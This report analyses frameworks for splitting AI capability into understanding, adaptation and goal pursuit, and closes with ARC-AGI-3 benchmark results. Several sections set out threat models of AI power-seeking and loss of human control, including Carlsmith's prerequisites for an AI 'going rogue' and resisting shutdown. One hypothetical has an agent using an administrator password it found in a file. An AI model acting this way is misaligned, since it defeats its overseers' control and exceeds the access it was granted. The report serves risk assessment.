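# Splitting AI capability into understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit to assess the risk of autonomous systems

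## What it means to split an AI system's capability into parts

An AI system's capability is what it can do. Testers usually report this as a single figure, such as the share of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme). A capability profile instead reports several ratings separately, much as a doctor reports blood pressure and eyesight without averaging them.

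One useful capability profile for systems that act with little supervision has three parts. *Understanding* means forming an accurate enough picture of an unfamiliar context, including the system's own place in it, to predict the effects of actions. *Adaptation* means changing methods, tools, skills or access so that more actions become available. *Goal pursuit* means choosing and carrying out a set of actions to bring about an outcome, and correcting course when they fail. No single work defines the division in these words, but several published frameworks come close to it under other names. The division is useful in practice because anyone deciding whether to deploy a system in an unfamiliar setting needs to know how it would fail there and how little it would take for it to succeed, which a total score does little to show.

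### Models, systems and tendencies

The split applies to AI systems, which include more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A scaffold that includes a command line lets a language model restart a server instead of only explaining how to do it, as it would in a chat window. An agent is a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

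The same glossary describes capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". A rating therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools, memory and permissions, and may not hold if any of them changes.

Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. The bias makes its rosters worse than the ones it is capable of producing, and more scheduling skill would not fix that.

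Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that capability and propensity need different mathematics. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success rises with ability and passes one half when ability equals the difficulty of the task, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity, by contrast, can be too strong or too weak. For example, a system might be offered $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a system that is too timid or too reckless can miss it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model propensity by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, which makes success likely in a band in the middle. In their tests, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,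 the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires them to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. An affordance is an opportunity to act that a tool or the environment gives a system.

Capability also does not determine autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction or correction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised in the background. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil give the example of an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs approval first. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on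 capability benchmarks, which leave out how much involvement an agent requires from its user.

### The classic single measure

The classic attempt to put all of this ability into one number comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. For *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) they gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at a sentence of their own: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the sentence into a sum:

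Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action, or the odds of each possible action.
- μ is one environment: a rule that takes the same history and returns the next observation, together with a reward between 0 and 1. The goal sits inside the environment, since the environment fixes what earns reward.
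- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the value achieved, meaning the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of complexity 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one of complexity 20.
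- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the final score.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. The data don't rule out this answer, but an intelligent guesser chooses the simpler pattern, and under the weighting, agents that do so score higher on average.

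The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that records how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one scores higher.

The measure has serious problems in practice. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) avoided computing K by sampling random programs as environments, and its scores ranked agents in the expected order. The choice of reference computer is a harder problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a different choice can move the theoretical agent with the top score arbitrarily close to the bottom, and any computable strategy arbitrarily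 close to the top. They therefore called the measure "entirely subjective".

For risk assessment, the larger difficulty may be weighting environments by complexity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A company's computer network takes far more than 100 bits to describe on any ordinary reference machine, so what an agent could do there would hardly affect its score.

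### What one number hides

Legg and Hutter wrote in their collection of definitions that capacities such as understanding and adaptation are implicit in their own definition of intelligence, because an agent needs them to succeed widely. That seems right, but it means the score mixes them together. The same collection includes the psychologist A. Anastasi's view that intelligence is "a composite of several functions", and a composite can be low for more than one reason.

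*Universal Intelligence* describes two small games that test different abilities. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever its move differs from its previous move. A crude table-learner does badly because it cannot relate one move to the last. In the other, the agent stands at the foot of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward at once, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down, when it earns much more. A learner with a longer memory masters the alternating game but stays at the foot of the slide because it considers only the next reward. The first failure comes from missing a pattern and the second from not planning ahead. If the two games carried equal weight and equal reward, an agent that solved only the alternating game would finish with the same total as one that solved only the slide.

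Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, too, often explains little about which ability a system has displayed. This matters because a system can be strong in one ability and weak in another. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, called the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems did well on some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones.

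A low score may not reflect how well a system thinks. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an essay on an online forum, argues that an agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals without having become less intelligent. The essay proposes using "competence" for what Legg and Hutter measure, and studying sensors, limbs, processing speed and understanding as separate contributors to it. An assessor still has to consider the legs, since a system's tools affect how dangerous it is. But a poor understanding of its surroundings may be harder to fix than missing legs, which are easy to replace.

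### One task and three ways to fail it

Suppose a company's nightly backup has failed, and the company asks an agent to restore it. The agent has never seen the network, and it has a command line on one machine and an account with ordinary rights.

The visible fault is that the storage disk is full, so the backup job stops with an error. Nobody has told the agent about the rest of the problem. A month ago, an engineer moved the customer database to a new server. The backup script still copies the old database, which no one uses any more, and the new server lacks the program that makes backup files. The oldest files on the full disk, from before the move, are the company's last good copies.

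Understanding here means working out what the situation is. The agent reads the error log and finds that the disk is full. It could stop there, but if it also checks the old database, it will see that the latest entry is a month old and trace the newer entries to the new server. It also has to understand its own situation, including which files its account can read and the fact that its commands run on machines other people are using.

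Adaptation begins when the agent finds that the backup program is missing and that its account cannot install software. It can write a short script using what the server already has, or it can ask an administrator for permission to install the program. Either way, it can now copy the right database, so its action space (the set of actions open to it at a given time) has grown.

Goal pursuit is largely a matter of doing things in the right order. The agent moves some files to another disk to make room for a fresh backup, then tests that backup by restoring the data to a spare directory. If the test fails, it finds out why. Once the test succeeds, the agent can safely switch the nightly schedule to the new script, and only then should it consider deleting anything old.

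An agent that can adapt and pursue goals but lacks understanding clears some space and gets the old backup job running. The job is marked successful every night, but it copies a database that nobody uses, and the company doesn't find out until it needs its data.

An agent that lacks adaptation diagnoses the whole problem and draws up a sound plan, but stops when it finds that a program it needs is missing, so the company gets an accurate diagnosis but no backup.

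Without goal pursuit, an agent may know the network and have a working script but still delete the old files first to make room. If the connection then drops halfway through the new backup, no good copy is left. An agent with a milder form of this weakness might make one perfect backup by hand but never change the schedule, so the job fails again the next night.

A strict pass-or-fail test gives all these agents zero, and a careless one, which checks only that the job finished, passes the agent that copied the wrong database. If an administrator installs one program, the agent that lacked adaptation can complete the task, but the agent looking at the wrong server still fails. An assessor who sees only the zeros cannot tell which agent is one small change away from succeeding, which is a problem when the assessor would prefer that the agent could not do the task.

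The distinctions between capability, propensity and autonomy apply to this task too. The agent might find an administrator's password in an old configuration file. Its capability determines whether it could use the password to install the program, and its propensity determines whether it would do so when it could ask instead. If the company required a person to approve each command, the agent would have less autonomy and the risk would change, but its skill would stay the same.

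### Two readings of "cooperative actions"

Goal pursuit requires "cooperative actions", which can mean two things. They can be steps that support one another within a single plan, such as freeing disk space before taking the backup, which one agent can do alone. They can also be the contributions of several agents, or of agents and people. For example, one agent might trace the database while another writes the script and a human administrator grants the access they need.

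Skill in one sense does not guarantee skill in the other. Bengio and colleagues use "miscoordination" for cases where actors share a goal but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. For example, one agent might tidy the storage disk while another is writing the new backup to it, and delete the half-written file as clutter. Both agents wanted the backup restored, and each had a reasonable plan. A test that gives one agent the whole job would never reveal this failure.

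Cooperativeness is a character trait, distinct from the ability to cooperate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 28 propensities and defines it as the tendency to prefer joint outcomes. The paper treats competitiveness, the tendency to prefer relative advantage, as a separate propensity because an agent can be high on both, as players in team games are. An agent that strongly prefers joint outcomes may still cooperate badly, for example by deleting its partner's file.

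## Published frameworks that make the split, compared

The split into understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit combines ideas from several published frameworks. Understanding and goal pursuit appear in nearly every framework for describing AI agents, usually under names such as awareness and planning. Adaptation is less common, and few authors define it to include gaining new actions as well as learning from experience. The closest frameworks had different purposes, from building driverless cars to judging whether AI could end human control of the world, and those purposes explain much of their disagreement about how to divide capability.

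### The closest match, from engineering

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, set out to explain what separates a thermostat from a driverless car. Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, defined autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means while adapting to changes around it. He divided that capacity into five functions:

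- *Perception* interprets signals from the environment, clears up ambiguity and picks out what is relevant.
- *Reflection* builds a model of the environment and keeps it up to date.
- *Goal management* chooses the goals that suit the current situation.
- *Planning* works out how to achieve them.
- *Self-adaptation* adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning, and can change how the agent manages goals and makes plans.

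Sifakis then sorted the functions into three groups that nearly match the split into understanding, adaptation and goal pursuit. Perception and reflection deal with "understanding" the situation (the quotation marks are his), goal management and planning deal with decisions, and self-adaptation keeps the decisions suited to the situation.

His account of planning is the most exact part. The planner works on a map of the environment's possible states. The agent controls some of the moves between states, but not others, such as another driver braking. A plan is a region of the map that contains no forbidden states, and no move outside the agent's control can lead out of it. The agent must also be able to reach its target from that region by choosing its own moves well. Most real environments are too large to map fully, so an agent looks a limited number of steps ahead and relies on rules of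 thumb.

A thermostat needs none of the five functions, because its readings require no interpretation and a fixed rule switches the heater on and off. For a chess robot, only goals and planning are difficult, because the whole board is visible and unambiguous. A driverless car needs all five. Sifakis measured a system's level of autonomy by noting whether a machine or a person performs each function.

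In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) kept the five functions and the grouping but used "adaptive" in two senses. They call the decision process adaptive because it weighs goals that may conflict in light of the current situation. They use "self-adaptation" to mean adjusting the goals themselves, and the processes for choosing and planning, over time. A delivery robot that gives way to a pedestrian is adaptive in the first sense. To be adaptive in the second sense, it would have to change how it ranks speed against caution after a month of near misses.

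Neither sense requires the agent to gain new actions. In the 2018 design, the self-adaptation module sends the goal manager two kinds of instructions: to change the estimates that affect which goals it picks, and to add or remove goals. An agent could do both very well and still have the same actions it started with.

Sifakis's later design, in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), comes closer to the idea of gaining new actions. It arranges the agent as three modules around a shared store of knowledge. A perception module describes the current state of the world, a reactive module predicts what could happen next and decides what to do, and a proactive module monitors the agent itself. The modules don't match the three-part split, because the predictive model, which is central to understanding, is now in the same module as planning.

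Sifakis places learning new skills and rearranging resources under self-fulfilment conditions. Like the conditions for survival, security and acceptance by other agents, these must stay satisfied for an agent to go on working. In his example, a driverless car whose map is several years old has to notice the problem and set itself the goal of updating the map. The proactive module selects that goal and the reactive module pursues it like any other, so adaptation here is goal pursuit directed at the agent itself. Sifakis considers self-fulfilment conditions the hardest to meet because the agent must recognise its own limitations.

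The 2026 design also separates several things that people usually group together as "ability". An agent has capabilities, which make an action feasible, competencies, which are powers of reasoning, aptitudes for dealing with other agents, and authority, which covers what it may do and what it may require of others. In the backup task from the previous section, installing the missing program would give the agent a capability, while permission to install it would give it authority.

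### Conditions for a dangerous agent

Writers on AI risk start from a harm and work back to the properties that a system would need to cause it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined a six-step argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the probability at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The argument concerns systems with three properties:

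- *Advanced capabilities*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it uses models of the world to work out plans that further its objectives, and it acts on those plans.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

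Carlsmith gives a rough test for strategic awareness. The system should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off, and it should use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but fails this test because it models only the game. Strategic awareness is narrower than understanding. The backup agent could know every server on the network without having worked out what it would gain by controlling them.

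Advanced capability differs from the other two properties because it sets a threshold for results, which a system may meet through any mixture of knowledge, planning and speed. This makes it more like a benchmark score than part of a capability profile.

In a later essay, Carlsmith broke agency down further into four "agency prerequisites" that an AI must meet to seek power in the way that most worries him. It must be able to search over plans and choose among them. A planning process must drive its behaviour in the case at hand, since a language model might be able to plan without its output coming from a plan. It must behave coherently enough over time to finish the plan instead of dropping it for other priorities. Finally, its search must include plans that involve going rogue, which takes a good model of the world, though an AI with such a model might still never consider those plans.

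Carlsmith separates these prerequisites from conditions on motives and incentives. The system must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for the power to be useful, and must prefer going rogue to its best alternative. He illustrates the incentives with an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with even odds of getting away with it. She may have the skill and still not try, because she likes her job, objects to lying and stealing, or fears being caught.

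*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars". *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and the freedom it has to change the world through them. *Goal-directedness* is the drive to pursue goals, which includes the capacity to prefer one outcome to another. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning. One pillar can be present without another. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances.

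The test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program passes because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that sorts images by estimating probabilities as accurately as it can does not. The image sorter would acquire a preference if its designers made it give one category twice the weight of another.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most kinds of loss of control. They use the division to design Scientist AI, a system that estimates the probability that an answer is true. They aim to remove its goal-directedness and minimize its affordances while leaving its intelligence intact.

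A looser split that circulates in online discussion of AI safety has four parts: goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act), situational awareness and planning capacity. For the backup agent, the goal is a working backup, and the implementation capacity is a command line and an account. Situational awareness includes knowing that the database has moved, and planning capacity leads the agent to test the new copy before deleting the old one. This version is useful because different systems can supply different parts. A route-planning app plans a journey that only its user wants to make, and a management consultant may diagnose a problem and plan the response while the client carries it out.

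### Profiles for regulators and researchers

Two further frameworks describe agents of every kind, dangerous or not. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, wanted regulators to be able to match oversight to the system in front of them. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew out four dimensions:

- *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
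- *Efficacy* is the ability to perceive the environment and have an effect on it.
- *Goal complexity* is how complicated a goal the agent can form or pursue.
- *Generality* is the range of roles and tasks in which it works well.

Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. In the summary below, the "principal" is whoever directs the agent, and "through people" means a human has to turn the agent's output into real effects.

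| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes without changing anything | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task | Limited impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task |
| 2 | Automates several tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Intermediate impact in a simulation, or limited impact through people | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
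| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | Comprehensive impact in a simulation, intermediate through people, or limited in the physical world | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that call for different mental abilities |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Comprehensive impact through people, or intermediate in the physical world | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human thought |
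| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Comprehensive impact in the physical world | Generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

To score efficacy, a rater gives 1, 2 or 3 points for the size of the agent's impact, then adds 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for acting through people or 2 for the physical world. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the result as a rule of thumb that needs refining, and the backup agent illustrates one reason. It can delete a company's last good copy of its data without a human intermediary, so it isn't acting through people. It isn't acting in a physical environment either, because the paper defines that by tangible objects, which files are not. An agent that works directly on computer systems therefore falls between the categories, although its mistakes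 can be as permanent as those made in the physical world.

The four ratings together make an "agentic profile". AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it has tools. The car and the language model tie on goal complexity, but the car acts more directly on the world and the language model can do more kinds of work. Averaging the ratings would hide most of these differences, giving 3.5 for the car and 3.25 for the language model.

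Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's profile can change while its underlying model stays the same. Tools can raise efficacy, for example, and memory can raise goal complexity by letting an agent carry out a series of actions over a longer period. They conclude that there is a case for regularly reassessing agents in each setting where people deploy them.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cast the net wider still. Their working paper, which they updated in July 2026, covers animals, people and machines. They doubt that one scale can rank agents and propose instead to place each agent in a space with seven dimensions:

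- *Representation*: detecting and representing the environment, the agent's own state and the behaviours available to it.
- *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals, and devoting resources such as energy or thought to them.
- *Expectation*: assigning an expected value to each available behaviour.
- *Decision-making*: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
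- *Planning and self-monitoring*: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- *Learning*: noticing when events differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
- *Autonomy*: exercising the other six more or less independently.

A sponge larva has a low profile. It can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts when dust builds up is also a low-profile agent. Both differ from a grain of sand in a current, even if the sand follows the same path, because they use information and their own resources to get something done.

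### How the components line up

The table below sorts the components by the closest part of the three-way split. "In part" marks a component that belongs in more than one column. For Sifakis's 2026 design, the table lists the self-fulfilment conditions and the functions inside the three modules.

| Framework | Understanding | Adaptation | Goal pursuit | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sifakis, 2018, and Harel and colleagues | Perception; reflection | Self-adaptation | Goal management; planning | – |
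| Sifakis, 2026 | Perception; situation awareness; self-awareness | Self-fulfilment conditions | Decision making; choice making | – |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Strategic awareness | – | Agentic planning | Advanced capabilities |
| Carlsmith, later essay | Consideration of rogue options (in part) | – | Agentic planning; execution coherence | Planning-driven behaviour; consideration of rogue options (in part); motivation and incentive prerequisites |
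| Informal four-way split | Situational awareness | – | Planning capacity | Goals; implementation capacity |
| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence (in part) | Intelligence (in part) | Intelligence (in part) | Affordances; goal-directedness |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | – | – | Goal complexity | Autonomy; efficacy; generality |
| Chai and Railton | Representation; expectation (in part); learning (in part) | Learning (in part) | Goal-directedness (in part); expectation (in part); decision-making; planning and self-monitoring | Goal-directedness (in part); autonomy |

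Some of these placements are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's row has no entry for understanding because their efficacy levels grade only the agent's impact on its environment, although their definition of efficacy also mentions perceiving it. An agent that misreads its surroundings may score lower on goal complexity, but so may one that reads them correctly and plans badly. The backup agent in the previous section that copied the wrong database could therefore easily get the same profile as the one that deleted the old files too early.

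The pillars of Bengio and colleagues have a similar weakness for this purpose. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and planning together, so an assessor couldn't tell from a low rating which of them was missing. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of its own situation, doesn't fall under a single pillar either. Bengio and colleagues describe it as drawing on all three: senses to observe with, a lasting internal state, and the reasoning to use the observations.

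### Where adaptation goes

Half the rows in the table have nothing under adaptation. Carlsmith left it out on purpose, saying that his agentic planners need not be able to modify themselves, learn while in use, or have any particular set of opportunities for action. The omission makes sense because adaptation is, in effect, what he was trying to explain. By "power" he means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, so a system that gains power widens its own options on a large scale. He argues that the other properties make this behaviour likely, so he could not also assume it.

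Affordances and implementation capacity are closely related to adaptation, but they describe the actions an agent can take at a given moment, whereas adaptation is the ability to add to those actions. The difference matters if an assessor lists an agent's tools before deployment and treats the list as fixed. Bengio and colleagues point out that skills such as persuasion and hacking give an agent a wider range of actions, because it can act through people and digitally controlled machinery. The list may therefore be out of date soon after the agent starts work.

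Frameworks that include something like adaptation usually define it as learning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists being adaptive separately from being reactive, proactive, social, deliberative or reflective. An agent is adaptive if experience improves how it handles the same situation. The paper calls undirected change "drift". This distinction is helpful because an agent that simply behaves differently each week has not adapted to anything. But an agent may meet the paper's definition of adaptive without any new actions.

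Learning and gaining actions can each happen without the other. The backup agent might learn from a failed run that one disk is slow, which improves its understanding of the network but gives it no new commands. It might also gain a new action without learning much, if an administrator installs a missing program at its request. Chai and Railton define learning as the revision of expectations, which fits the slow disk better than the new program, so the table puts learning partly under understanding.

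*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) may contain the closest published concept to adaptation as used here. It contrasts systems whose designers fix their actions in advance, such as a manufacturing robot that follows set routines, with systems that combine actions in new ways for unfamiliar problems. It also grades how well a system understands its environment and how well it coordinates its goals, so it comes close to the full three-part split. But it emphasizes combining actions and tools, which would include writing a backup script from commands already on the server. Gaining access that the agent did not have before is a further step, and often the one that a security team cares about most.

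### Autonomy as a part or as a separate axis

The frameworks disagree more openly about autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as one of four dimensions. Sifakis uses the term for the whole, which consists of the five functions. Chai and Railton put autonomy last in their list of seven but define it in terms of the others, so it is less another ability than a description of how an agent uses the abilities it has.

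There is a good case for giving regulators a rating for autonomy, because how closely people need to watch a system depends on how much it does without them, whatever its skills. But the levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale mix what a system could do alone with what its principal lets it do alone. The backup agent would rate low if a person had to approve every command it issued. An agent that gets lost without help would also rate low, but removing the approval step would make little difference in its case.

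Mixing the two also leads to double counting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity, so one improvement can raise two ratings that look independent. Assessors can avoid this by keeping autonomy out of the capability profile and recording it as the permissions and oversight in a particular deployment, but they then have to test separately how well the agent copes without help.

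### Having goals and being good at reaching them

"Goal-directed" can mean that a system has goals or that it is good at achieving them. Bengio and colleagues use the first sense and place planning under intelligence. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, goal complexity mostly measures skill, but the top level, level 5, requires an agent to generate its own goals. A system that could carry out any plan a user gave it but never formed a goal of its own would apparently reach only level 4.

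The choice changes how each framework classifies the same system. For example, a language model might have learned only to predict human text and write a good plan whenever asked. For Bengio and colleagues, it is not goal-directed, since it has no preference about what happens. Carlsmith would not call it an agentic planner either, because it doesn't write the plan to further objectives of its own. It could still score well on a scale that measures skill.

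This report treats goal pursuit as a skill. The goal may come from a user, and whether a system has preferences of its own is a question about propensity. One reason to separate skill from propensity is that a goal can be much easier to supply than the skill to reach it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn even their Scientist AI into an agent by building a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and feeds back the results. A few lines of instructions in that program would then supply the goal, while a system with no preferences of its own would supply nearly all the ability to reach it.

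## Understanding an unfamiliar context

A user can give an agent a goal in one sentence, but the agent usually has to find out for itself how its surroundings work. Company networks differ, for example, so an agent can rely only partly on remembered answers. It has to learn how each network works from what it sees and from what happens when it acts.

### From observation to prediction

Suppose an agent faces a grid of coloured cells and a few unlabelled buttons, with no instructions. It first picks out a blue square, some grey blocks and a yellow bar along the top. Even this step takes judgement, because the agent receives only a colour for each cell and has to decide which cells belong together.

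An agent presses a button. A blue square moves one cell to the right and a bar gets shorter. The bar might show how many moves the agent has left, or the distance to something on the right. Pressing the same button again would teach the agent little, since the bar would get shorter under both hypotheses. Moving left is a better test, because the bar would shrink if it counts moves and grow if it shows distance. The agent moves left, the bar shrinks, and the agent drops the distance hypothesis. It can now predict when it will run out of moves and choose a route short enough to finish.

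An internal representation that produces such predictions is a world model, and theorists have proved, under certain assumptions, that competent agents need one. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) divides the work of building one into two problems. *State grounding* is turning raw observations into objects and properties that the agent can track, and *mechanism discovery* is finding out how actions change them. The agent repairing the nightly backup has to do both. It must pick out the database, the script and the disk from pages of log entries, then work out which affects which. If it treats the old and new databases as one object, it may learn accurate rules but apply them to the wrong server.

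Experiments are riskier on a live network than in a game. An agent could learn what an unlabelled script does by running it, but the script might permanently delete files, so reading it first is better. Two agents can reach the same understanding but do very different amounts of damage while learning.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet made this kind of economy central to his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any one task is a poor guide to it. Leaving out some detail, his measure for a task that the system has learned to a set standard is:

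learning efficiency = generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

- *Generalization difficulty* is how far the task departs from anything the system has prepared for.
- *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system had before it started.
- *Experience* is the relevant information it took in while learning.

The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones. If two agents play a card game equally well, one after ten million practice rounds and the other after ten, a test of skill would rate them the same, but Chollet's measure would rate the second far higher. Legg and Hutter's formula also rewards quick learners to some extent, but it gives full credit for knowledge that a designer built in.

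Like Legg and Hutter's K, Chollet's quantities cannot be computed exactly, so his benchmarks control them indirectly. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. These two benchmarks provide all the evidence, while the third requires the test-taker to gather it.

### Games without instructions

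In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes 135 small video games. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and holds back 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of five keys, undo or click on a cell, though each game offers only some of these actions. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers assumed only basic notions that people share, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked pairs of games for overlap by testing whether one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions.

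The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but gives no hint of what winning involves. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a scaffold for these games, says the player has to infer the role of each object, the rules for how things change, any hidden states and the possible goals. A player might guess from the layout that a shape should reach a matching outline. If the level ends when it does, the guess was probably right. The opening level is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, which can reveal the goal. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones.

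The scoring compares the agent's actions with those of people seeing the game for the first time. For each level that the agent completes, the score is:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% on it, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 2 counting twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the first three of five levels gets at most 6/15, or 40%.

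Under these rules, an agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, lower than the 40% for an agent that matches people on the first three levels and never solves the last two. An assessor worried about what an agent could eventually work out should therefore look at the completion rate as well as the overall score.

The benchmark also mixes understanding with other skills. The foundation lists four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Exploration and modelling belong to understanding, as does most of goal-setting, since the goal already exists and the player has to discover it. Planning and execution belong to goal pursuit. *DiG-bench* (2026), a similar set of text-based games, tests a model both with and without the rules, which is one way to separate understanding from goal pursuit. A model that wins only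 when given the rules can play the game but can't work out how to play it on its own.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. For every game, at least two of the ten people who tried it finished all its levels, but OpenAI estimated from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

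Models then improved quickly. The table gives scores on the games held back for testing commercial models. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup uses memory features from the model's developer.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
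| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays both GPT-6.2 Astra scores, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the Fable 5.2 score. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It doesn't name the setup, but it was probably the adapted one.

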